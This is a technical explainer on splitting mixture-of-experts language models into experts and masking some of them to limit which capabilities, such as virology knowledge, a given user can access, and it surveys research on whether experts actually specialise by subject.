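# Splitting large AI models into experts and limiting which experts a user can reach

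## What does it mean to split a model into experts and give a user only some of them?

A large language model picks up knowledge of many subjects as it learns to predict text. The company that runs it usually gives every customer access to the whole model. In theory, the company could instead build the model from modules that each hold knowledge of a subject or a skill, and let each customer use only some of them. A module here is any set of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) that the company can switch on or off as a unit.

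A provider might serve both a vetted biosecurity laboratory, whose staff need advanced virology for their jobs, and the general public. As Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains, it could do this by data filtering, which means training one model without the virology texts and a second model with them. A second training run is prohibitively expensive for the largest models, and the number of runs doubles with each sensitive subject that can be allowed or withheld, so four subjects would require 16. With a modular model, the provider would train once, then give the laboratory the full model and the public the same model with the virology module turned off.

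Training a model to refuse dangerous questions is difficult because people can ask the same question for good or bad reasons. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does a person trying to alter a virus so that it escapes immunity. The wording is identical, so the harm depends on who is asking and why. If the model refuses, it fails the researcher, but if it answers, an attacker can split one plainly harmful request into innocent-looking ones and combine the answers. This is called the dual-use dilemma. A dual-use capability is an ability, such as knowledge of virology, that serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

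The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out for computer security in 1975, holds that each user should have only the permissions that the task requires. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More, No Less* that deployed language models almost never follow it, and they attribute this to a problem of definition. An administrator can lock a file because it is a separate object, but it is less clear what "access" means inside a language model. They define a user's privilege as the internal computations that the user's request can reach. Lowering privilege therefore reduces what the model can compute for that request, whereas refusal training leaves every computation reachable and relies on the model's learned behavior. Rauba and colleagues lower privilege by simplifying the model's weight matrices, without any experts, but their definition also applies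 to models split into experts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use the term "capability profile" for the set of capabilities that a given user or deployment is allowed.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers. After the last layer, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Each layer consists mainly of attention, which lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at other positions, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position's vector separately. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process every token.

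A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block, in many or all of its layers, with a set of parallel feed-forward networks called experts. Only a few of them process any given token. A small learned component, the router, makes the choice. In the version that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced, the router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of learned weights and so obtains one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores (top-k selection) and converts them into weights that add up to one. The output of the layer is

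y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts,

where x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. An expert outside the top k has a weight of zero, so the computer need not run it.

It matters for access that the router chooses experts anew for every token in every layer. An expert is therefore not a small self-contained model that takes over when the conversation turns to its subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that the tokens of a single input go to different experts, and that a task ends up using most or all of them. Their own model has 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active for each token, and it uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters on any one token.

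The other feature is that the router does not control a large part of the model. Every token passes through the attention parameters and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). Many recent models, including EMO, also have one or more experts that are always active, and the layer adds their outputs to the sum above. All of these parameters are called shared parameters. Any knowledge of virology stored in them stays available to every user, whichever experts the provider withholds.

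### A worked example of masking

If a layer has four experts and k = 2, and the router scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0 for a token, it keeps the first two. It turns their scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, the first expert gets a weight of 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 and the second gets 0.27.

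Now suppose the provider believes that the first expert holds the model's knowledge of virology, which the user isn't cleared to access. Masking excludes that expert while the model runs, before the router chooses. The software does this by replacing the expert's score with minus infinity, which puts it last in the ranking and which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The router then picks the two highest-scoring experts of the remaining three, which are the second and third. Their weights are 2.72 / 4.37 = 0.62 and 1.65 / 4.37 = 0.38.

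| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight with all four available | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight with expert 1 masked | masked | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |

The timing of the mask matters because if the router chose first and the provider then discarded the first expert's output, only the second expert's output would remain, with a weight of 0.27. The layers above rarely if ever receive such an input in training. Masking before the choice keeps two experts active, with weights that add up to one. Some models do the arithmetic in a different order. EMO applies softmax to all the scores before it selects experts. This doesn't change which experts are chosen, but in this example the weights would be 0.58 and 0.21 without the mask and 0.51 and 0.31 with it.

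With the mask on, the layer still produces an output of the usual shape and the model still writes an answer. That answer may be poor because the second and third experts contain no knowledge of virology. It may be as good as before because they contain enough between them, with help from the shared parameters. Or the first expert may have been doing a general job, such as handling scientific vocabulary, and the user now gets slightly worse answers on every subject. The routing arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so a working mask is not evidence that the model has lost a capability.

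In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) added new experts to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained them on tool use (calling outside software to complete a task), and masked them for unauthorised requests before top-k selection. They guarantee that an unauthorised request runs none of the private experts, but explicitly do not guarantee that the public part of the model lacks the skill. Even when the mask works perfectly, an excluded user can still have much of the ability. On 75 fresh tasks that required a tool, the model succeeded 72.0% of the time with the private experts, while the original public model, which had no private experts, succeeded 50.7% of the time.

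Masking can be reversed from one request to the next, which makes it attractive to a provider with many kinds of customer. Excision permanently deletes an expert's weights. A user who sends prompts to a remote model would see the same output either way, because the same experts do the computing. But if somebody steals or publishes the weights, the masked experts are still in the file.

### Three tests of separability

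Testing whether a provider can withhold a capability by withholding experts requires measuring what the remaining model can do. This takes three tests, because a model can pass any one of them and fail the others.

The kept experts must suffice for the permitted tasks. To check this, a provider can score the whole model on those tasks, then score it again with only the kept experts. Wang and colleagues did this for a range of academic subjects, keeping the quarter of the experts most relevant to each. An ordinary MoE model lost about 10 percentage points, while EMO, which they had trained for such use, lost about 1. This test doesn't measure performance on forbidden subjects, so a provider who tested only chemistry wouldn't notice if the kept experts were also good at virology.

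Switching off an expert must make the model worse at that expert's subject without making it worse at others. Researchers call switching off an expert an ablation, and they call the expert selective to the degree that the damage stays within its subject. Selectivity is lost when capabilities are entangled, meaning that they rely on the same parameters and removing one damages the other. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

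In this test, Roland and colleagues express a model's performance on a subject as a compute ratio, the fraction of the normal training compute at which an ordinary model would have predicted that subject's text equally well. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost. In an experiment on children's stories sorted by topic, they switched off the module for one topic, and the ratio for that topic fell to 0.61. A separate model that had never read a story on the topic scored 0.65, because most of what a model needs to predict such stories is general knowledge of English and of stories. Results on this test should therefore be compared with those of a model trained on filtered data, rather than with zero.

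The withheld capability must also be hard to recover. A user might recover it with clever prompts that draw on the experts still available. A user who can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on chosen examples, might also recover it that way. Roland and colleagues test for this by fine-tuning on 512 text sequences from the removed subject, about half a million tokens, and then measuring the capability again. Post-hoc unlearning, which adjusts a finished model's weights to make it lose a capability, often does badly on this test because a few examples can bring the capability back. No method can rule out recovery entirely, since an attacker with enough data and computing power can teach virology to a model that never knew any. The standard is therefore whether recovery takes about as much data and computing power as teaching the subject from scratch.

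### Where the idea came from

Mixture-of-experts models are much older than any plan to use them for access control. Shazeer and colleagues trace the approach to work by Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton in 1991. In the early designs, the mixture was the whole model. Eigen and colleagues made it a component inside a deeper network in 2013, and Shazeer and colleagues then scaled that component to thousands of experts, in models with up to 137 billion parameters.

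Their motive was efficiency. A network with more parameters can absorb more knowledge, but in a dense model every added parameter adds work for every token. With experts, the number of parameters can grow while the work per token stays about the same. In one comparison at a roughly fixed computing budget, a model with 4,096 experts had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 24% below that of comparable models without the extra experts. Shazeer and colleagues also found that, without correction, a router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, which then learn faster and receive still more tokens, so they added a penalty for uneven use. Training thus rewards good prediction and balanced use of the experts, but not gathering a subject into one expert where a provider could find it. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, writing about how to keep models within an assigned scope, warn that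 the experts are not subject specialists despite the name.

*DEMix Layers* (2021) proposed experts for separate domains of text and noted that a developer could remove some to restrict unwanted domains. This would change the model for every user. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Hua and colleagues, 2023) presented an early design that limits experts according to the individual user. The researchers trained one expert per "security domain" and had the model pick the most relevant experts from those the user may access.

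They were worried about confidentiality. For instance, a company's coding assistant should not leak code from repositories that a given employee may not open. So they set a very strict standard called non-interference, which requires the output to be exactly the same whatever the forbidden training data contained. An ordinary router fails this standard because it is trained on everyone's data, so they had to design a different one. The standard protects particular texts rather than whole subjects, so an assistant could meet it and still explain virology to anybody if the permitted texts cover it.

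Most early proposals for handling dangerous knowledge dealt with whole models or separate services. A little-noticed forum post, *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma* (2023), imagined specialised AI services, including one for virology, with the dangerous knowledge either erased or open only to users with security clearance. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, suggested giving ordinary users a model that had undergone unlearning and approved users the full one. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers could build "savants" that excel in some domains and remain ignorant of hazardous ones, and warned that this ignorance might reduce the model's capability more broadly. Their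 discussion of savants does not consider giving different users access to different experts.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described the simplest option as two models, one with a capability X and one without it. It also described an alternative in which everyone uses the model with X, and permissions are checked only when a request involves X. Wybitul proposed triggering that check from inside the model. A virology question would activate a virology expert, and a mechanism outside the model would detect the activation, look up the user's authorisation, and stop generation if there was none. An attacker who avoided detection by keeping the expert inactive would also lose the knowledge stored in it, provided that the knowledge was stored nowhere else. Wybitul proposed confining the knowledge to the expert partly through gradient routing, which lets chosen training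 data update only chosen parameters, and described the scheme as theoretical and untested.

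## Do the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models correspond to subjects?

Blocking a user's access to a model's knowledge of virology would be simple if one expert held all of it. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary MoE models, which aren't trained to be divisible, contain such experts. Most of their evidence comes from observing which experts process which text, without switching any off.

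*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a disagreement over what experts specialize in. The 2024 papers that introduced DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE reported that experts adapt to broad domains, such as code or biology. Papers on Mixtral and OpenMoE from the same year found that routing depends mostly on the token itself or on syntax. The Mixtral team wrote that "we do not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" by topic. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) quotes this remark as typical of the difficulty of finding such patterns.

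Both camps fed the model text with a known label, such as code or scientific papers, and counted how often the router picked each expert. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can mislead. The labels are few and broad, while a layer may have 128 experts. A label also covers a whole document, but the router picks experts for each token, and a mathematics problem about a shopkeeper is largely ordinary storytelling. Finally, counting treats an expert that barely affects the output the same as one that supplies most of it.

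Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models studied. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral's experts look alike because its developers started them as copies of a dense model's feed-forward block. They attribute OpenMoE's result to insufficient training. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they compared the experts that processed the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones, so the token's identity matters most near the input and its context matters more deeper in the model.

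### Routing follows similarity

Because a token's scores are its vector h multiplied by the router's matrix P, the difference between any two tokens' scores has an upper limit:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If two vectors are close together, their scores are close too, and the router will usually send both tokens to similar experts. The reverse doesn't hold. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, the router reduces 2,048 numbers to 128 scores, so very different vectors can end up with the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick derive a tighter version of this limit, which counts mainly the directions in which the vectors vary most, and find the expected pattern in five models.

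This explains why some researchers found that experts correspond to subjects. Mathematical text and general web text produce different vectors on average, so they use different experts on average. But a token's vector reflects much besides the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions by 60 models to 30 questions from a mathematics competition and recorded which experts processed them in three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. When two different models had solved the same question, the lists overlapped by about 60%, which is no more than when one model had solved two different questions. Within mathematics, then, which model wrote a solution affected routing about as much as which question it answered. All the questions were mathematical, so this result doesn't rule out a group of mathematics experts.

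They also gave gpt-oss-20b a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the later layers, the model used nearly the same experts while reading the two texts, but expert use diverged once it began to answer the question. Another model, ERNIE-4.5, showed no comparable effect. Still, a provider can't rely on the prompt alone to predict which experts an answer will need.

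### Experts that serve every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that are used heavily whatever the subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains. In each layer of three models, they found a "standing committee" of a few experts that ranked near the top in almost every domain. In one late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 4 of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. In a middle layer of OLMoE, a committee of two received 29.7%. Words such as "the" and "which" repeatedly activated the committee, while chemical symbols and biomedical identifiers were spread across many other experts.

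DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two always-active experts, which its developers added so that the rest could specialise. A committee still formed among the rest. But by default the researchers measured the routing only at the last token of each question, and in a multiple-choice test that token may be much the same whether the question is about law or chemistry. The committee's share of the work could be considerably smaller over a whole text.

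Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, also found that general experts dominate in Mixtral and two other older models. They call an expert a domain expert if the router picks it often and confidently for one kind of text, and a driver expert if slightly changing its router scores changes the model's predictions a lot. Only a minority of experts strongly preferred a domain. On MMLU, domain experts responded to words such as "treaty" and "hypertension", while driver experts responded to "what", "how" and "because".

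An expert can belong to both groups. This would be a problem for a provider, because an expert that specialises in a forbidden subject might also influence the model's answers in general. But the study is weak evidence about subjects. Its three "domains" were emotions in television dialogue, school mathematics and the whole of MMLU, which covers many subjects. The paper also defines its domain score so that high values indicate specialisation, but then interprets low values as indicating specialisation.

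### Polysemantic neurons

Each expert turns a token's vector into a list of intermediate numbers, called neurons, and combines them into its output. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. If a provider withholds a polysemantic neuron to limit access to one subject, that neuron also becomes unavailable for the other subjects that use it.

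Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing to measure how polysemantic neurons are in 12 models, some dense and some MoE. They tested 58 concepts covering parts of speech, LaTeX (a typesetting language), programming code and ordinary text. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and held back a quarter for testing. They found the k neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from those neurons alone. They repeated this for values of k from 1 to 64. A concept that the classifier can recognise from one neuron is tracked cleanly by that neuron, while one that requires dozens is spread across the network.

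Probes that used a single neuron often scored nearly perfectly on MoE experts but much lower on dense models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion, so using more parameters per token doesn't explain the result. MoE models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also did better. Neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128 experts, matched single concepts more closely than those in Mixtral, which activates 2 of 8. A plausible reason is that the router sends each expert only a narrow selection of tokens, so the expert's neurons have fewer concepts to represent.

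The comparison does favour the MoE models in two ways. The probes on each expert were tested only on tokens the router had sent to that expert, which made the tokens easier to classify. The researchers also kept the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with thousands of experts many more chances of a good result. The finding shows that MoE models contain clean neurons for many concepts, but it is weaker evidence about the typical neuron.

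### Narrow operations and mixed jobs

Herbst and colleagues then labelled hundreds of whole experts. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages where the expert contributed most to the output and asked for a one-sentence description. A language model then had to use the description to tell 10 new passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

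The labels describe narrow operations more often than subjects. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and an expert near the input completes chemical word endings such as "-amine". A few are closer to subjects, including one for patents and legal citations and one in Qwen3 for the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that both camps were partly right, because an expert may work only within one domain but performs a particular task there. Masking the bracket-closing expert would probably spoil a document's formatting without affecting the model's knowledge of mathematics.

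Lasy and colleagues dispute that one short description can cover what an expert does. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing. For every expert in one late layer of each of two models, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single coherent domain would have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

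They offer two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. Herbs and C code rarely appear together, so one expert can handle both with little interference, whereas two closely related topics would interfere with each other. The penalty for using experts unevenly may also contribute. A text is mostly about one subject, so when the model learns from only a few texts at a time, the penalty pushes the router to spread that subject's tokens over many experts.

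Lasy and colleagues also tested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues more strictly, using sets of 100 passages in which the expert was active in only 15. The method's average F1 was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, against 0.49 and 0.60 for their own method, which describes an expert through many features. Scores from the original and stricter tests aren't directly comparable, because answering "active" every time earns 0.67 on the original and 0.26 on the stricter one. But the original labels came from the passages where each expert had its strongest effect, so they can describe an expert's most prominent function accurately and miss others that a provider would also remove by masking the expert.

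Zhuo and colleagues found clearer specialization by measuring what each expert contributes after the router has chosen it. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so they could calculate each expert's share of every feature. Between 85% and 93% of features, depending on the layer, had only one or two experts that supplied a large share. In layer 30, 86.7% of the features sampled from one expert concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% of those sampled from the other experts.

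Zhuo and colleagues found no small group of generalists, even in layer 46, where Wang, Xu and colleagues had found that three experts of the same model took half of the routing weight. Zhuo and colleagues averaged over 1.5 billion tokens of varied text, which is a better guide to an expert's overall work than the last token of test questions. Their labels probably make the experts look more narrowly focused than they are, because a language model wrote each label in at most nine words and was allowed to ignore less common themes. Even so, some labels paired unrelated topics, such as competitive programming in Python and *Star Wars*.

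### Specialisation below the level of the expert

If experts have mixed jobs, the specialised unit may be smaller than an expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in the experts of six models by how much it contributes to the output on a given kind of text. The score for neuron i in expert e is

I = √( Σ [p(t) a(t)]² ) × ‖w‖, summed over all tokens t in the text.

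Here a(t) is the neuron's activation, and p(t) is the router's weight for the neuron's expert. The vector w is what the neuron adds to the expert's output per unit of activation, so its length ‖w‖ measures how strongly the neuron can affect that output. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active, the router gives its expert a large weight, and ‖w‖ is large.

They used nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All but code came in two formats, multiple-choice questions and free text. They split each group into two sets of 64 documents and picked the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each set. Two sets from the same group shared 58–74% of their top neurons, depending on the model, while sets from different groups shared 15–24%. Random picks would share about 6%.

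Different documents in a group rely on many of the same neurons within each expert. Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap that would arise if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, but chosen at random. The real overlap was 22–40 percentage points higher, so it can't be explained only by each group using its own experts and every neuron in them scoring highly.

They then looked at exclusive neurons, those in the top 6.25% for one group and no other. These made up 28–40% of a group's top neurons on average. They called an expert "enriched" for a group if the group accounted for a significantly larger share of the exclusive neurons in that expert than in the whole layer. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given group, and they held 66–83% of its exclusive neurons. The router also tended to favour these experts for that group's text.

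The figures partly support what each camp reported. The neurons for medicine are concentrated enough that the router sends medical text to some experts more than others, which is the pattern the OLMoE team saw. But enrichment is relative, so if medicine accounts for 10% of exclusive neurons overall, an expert where it accounts for 20% can count as enriched even though the other 80% belong to other kinds of text. At the level of whole experts, there are then no clear boundaries between topics, as the Mixtral team found. Common words that appear in every subject also lead subjects to share experts, in line with the token-based view, though the difference between domains mostly persisted when Zhou and colleagues compared only such shared tokens.

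### What a provider would have to withhold

In the labels that Zhuo and colleagues published for layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of the 128 experts deal mainly with biology or medicine: two with biomedical terms, one with anatomy and physiology, one with genetics and disease, and one with treatment advice. A sixth combines medical symptoms with wellness, and a seventh combines muscles and fitness with coding algorithms. None of the labels mentions viruses. A provider who masked all seven experts would remove ordinary health advice and some programming ability, and would still have to do the same in the model's other 47 layers.

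The neuron counts are further evidence that withholding whole experts is a coarse way to withhold even a subject as broad as medicine, of which virology is only a small part. In this model, about 21 of the 128 experts in a layer are enriched for a typical group of text, and together they hold 83% of the group's exclusive neurons. Masking those experts would leave the other 17% in place and would also disable neurons that serve other subjects. Most of a group's top neurons aren't exclusive, partly because Zhou and colleagues split some subjects across groups. For example, a neuron that serves both medical questions and medical prose counts as shared.

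A provider could withhold individual neurons instead, but it would have to choose the texts used to find them carefully. Averaged over several selection sizes, the top neurons for multiple-choice questions and for free text on the same content overlapped by only 35%, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. A search using only a multiple-choice test such as WMDP could therefore miss many of the neurons that matter when a user asks for a written explanation. It would also be best to search the finished model. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons keeps changing throughout pretraining, even when the ranking of experts looks stable, and largely settles only after the first round of fine-tuning on example answers.

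All of this applies to ordinary training, whereas EMO's special training produces groups of experts that match subjects much more closely. Observing which experts an ordinary model uses most for a subject also doesn't show how much the model depends on them, because other experts may be able to compensate when a provider masks those experts.

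## What happens when a group of experts is switched off in an ordinary model?

Researchers collect routing statistics while every expert is available. To find out which experts an answer depends on, they have to switch some off and measure what changes.

Measuring how much an expert adds to the output doesn't show what would happen if it were switched off, because even the largest contributor may be replaceable. Herbst and colleagues tested 30 of OLMoE's experts with sentences written to activate each one, and measured how much the expert raised the score of a word it should promote. In most cases the expert was either the largest contributor in its layer or among the eight largest. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert.

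An ablation also needs a comparison, because a model learns to predict text with all its experts in place and removing any of them may do some harm. If a model gets worse at Arabic after a researcher masks the 16 experts it uses most for Arabic, masking any other 16 might have done as much harm. Masking random sets of 16 shows how much harm to expect from losing that many experts.

The researcher must also test the model on other subjects. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a few experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 whose removal makes the models repeat themselves and lose the ability to reason. These experts are the same whether the text is mathematics, code or an encyclopedia. A researcher who masked them and tested only virology would see the model's performance collapse and might wrongly conclude that they were the virology experts.

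### Do the most-used experts matter most?

Researchers often measure harm as a rise in the model's loss. The loss for a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises by 1 nat, the probability the model gives the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four common statistics predict which experts matter. The statistics were how often the router picks an expert, the average weight it gives that expert, the average size of the expert's activations, and how much those activations vary. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the experts the router had chosen by one statistic, removed the output of the highest-ranked expert, and measured the change in loss. They then did the same for the lowest-ranked expert. They tested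 each statistic on five layers in each of three models. Removing the higher-ranked expert did not reliably do more harm in any of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

A further experiment on OLMoE suggests why. Removing seven of the eight active experts from one of the early or middle layers tested raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, while removing only two from the last layer raised it by 0.155 nats. Engmann and colleagues conclude that developers who delete "unimportant" experts succeed because almost any choice is harmless in most layers, not because their statistics identify the right experts.

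That conclusion is probably too strong for a provider's purposes. The experiments removed experts from one layer at one token position, whereas a provider would mask experts in many layers for the whole conversation. The statistics were also calculated over general encyclopedic text. An expert's overall popularity may be uninformative even if the experts that the router favours for Arabic matter a lot for Arabic.

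### Six families of experts in Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested groups of experts chosen by subject in Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. Each layer has 128 experts, 8 of which are active for each token, plus one that is always active.

The researchers first ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert. For each of six categories (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they picked the 16 experts that the router favoured most compared with other text. They fixed these groups before switching anything off, so that they couldn't adjust them afterwards to get a cleaner result. Then they masked one group at a time, before the router chose its experts, and measured the model's loss on all six categories.

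A family had to meet two conditions to count as a module. The harm to its own category had to exceed the average harm from about ten random sets of 16 experts by more than two standard deviations. The harm to any other category had to be at most a third of the harm to its own. Salomone and colleagues applied a lenient version of these conditions, which used the measured values, and a strict version, which allowed for sampling error. The strict version used the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the harm to the family's own category and the high end for the harm to each of the others.

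| Family masked | Harm to its own category (nats) | Threshold from random sets | Worst harm to another category | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail | fail |
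| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | fail | fail |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict version of the test. Masking it cut the probability the model gave the correct next token in Arabic to about a sixth. Masking random sets of 16 experts raised the loss on Arabic by up to 0.64 nats, so an increase within that range would not have distinguished the Arabic family from any other 16 experts.

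Switching off five of the six families harmed their own category more than switching off random sets of experts did, so the router's preferences contain information about what the model uses. The usual problem was that switching off a family also harmed other categories.

### Why Spanish, mathematics and code failed

The Spanish result depended on the text used. On passages from FLoRes-200, a set of texts translated into many languages, masking the Spanish family affected mainly Spanish. On Wikipedia articles, it also raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, about a third of the increase on Spanish. The Spanish and Arabic families share two experts, but the researchers didn't test whether those two caused the damage to Arabic.

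For mathematics, the result depended on the measure. Judged by the loss on correct solutions, the family looked selective until the researchers allowed for sampling error. When they scored the model's own answers instead, masking the family lowered its score by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute this to the model using the same experts to reason about mathematics and other subjects, which doesn't show up when it only has to predict a short answer. The samples were small, though, and the drops correspond to 4 questions out of 25 and about 9 out of 80.

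Code showed the opposite pattern. Masking the code family raised the loss by 1.29 nats on the text of programming problems and by 0.62 nats on the text of mathematics problems, but the model solved as many programming problems as before, out of 60. Sixty problems are too few to rule out a modest decline. Still, a provider who looked only at the loss might have wrongly concluded that a user could no longer get working programs from the model.

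Salomone and colleagues suggest that languages are easier to separate than skills because each language has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can easily detect. Chinese doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also has a distinctive script, yet its family clearly failed. Arabic was the only success among the six, so it is impossible to tell what made it different.

### How far the Command A+ result can be trusted

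A test that rejects almost everything may be too insensitive, so Salomone and colleagues ran the same procedure on Qwen3-30B-A3B. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) had found no overlap in that model between the experts that specialise in non-English languages and those that specialise in mathematics or medicine. The procedure recovered a similar separation. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the sets of favoured experts for two languages overlapped by 0.60 on average, while the sets for a language and a task overlapped by only 0.19. In Command A+ the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40.

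This positive control compares routing, not the effects of masking, so it shows that the procedure can detect separate groups of favoured experts but not that a known module would pass the ablation test. There was also no negative control, meaning a model known to have no modules, so nobody knows how often a family would pass the test by chance.

Compressing the model's weights doesn't explain the result. The main tests used a version stored at 4 bits per weight, but Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict rule when the tests were rerun at full precision. Spanish, which had passed the lenient rule by 0.002 nats in the main tests, failed it at full precision.

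Two features of the design matter more. The "worst harm" figures compare languages only with languages and skills only with skills, so switching off the Arabic family could have damaged the model's coding without the family failing the test. The researchers also appear to have masked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, since they report that the Spanish and Arabic families share numbers 30 and 86. The numbers are arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next. Choosing experts separately for each layer might produce cleaner families. The result is therefore good evidence against the simplest way of dividing this one model, but it doesn't rule out other ways of dividing ordinary MoE models.

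### When other experts fill the gap

Ablation can also make an expert look less important than it is. If two experts can each supply the same fact, masking only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and argues that it leads interpretability researchers to miss some causes.

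Several models show signs of such redundancy. When Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the experts in Command A+ that serve every category, the MMLU-Pro score fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse. An expert that the router uses for every category is therefore not necessarily essential to the model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared OLMoE with a dense model, OLMo-7B, on 906 simple facts and associations, such as the capital of a country or the opposite of an adjective. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely next words. Masking the most important 1% of feed-forward neurons reduced the dense model's score by 96% but OLMoE's by only 35%. Masking the ten most important attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, reduced the dense model's score by 50% and OLMoE's by 9%.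 OLMoE's score fell less even though it has a quarter as many heads, so masking ten removed a larger share of them.

The researchers conclude that MoE models store knowledge in a more distributed way. But OLMoE was also trained on twice as much text as the model it was compared with, and on a different mixture, which may account for part of the gap. The researchers removed neurons and heads rather than whole experts, so the figures don't show how much knowledge a model would lose if an expert were masked.

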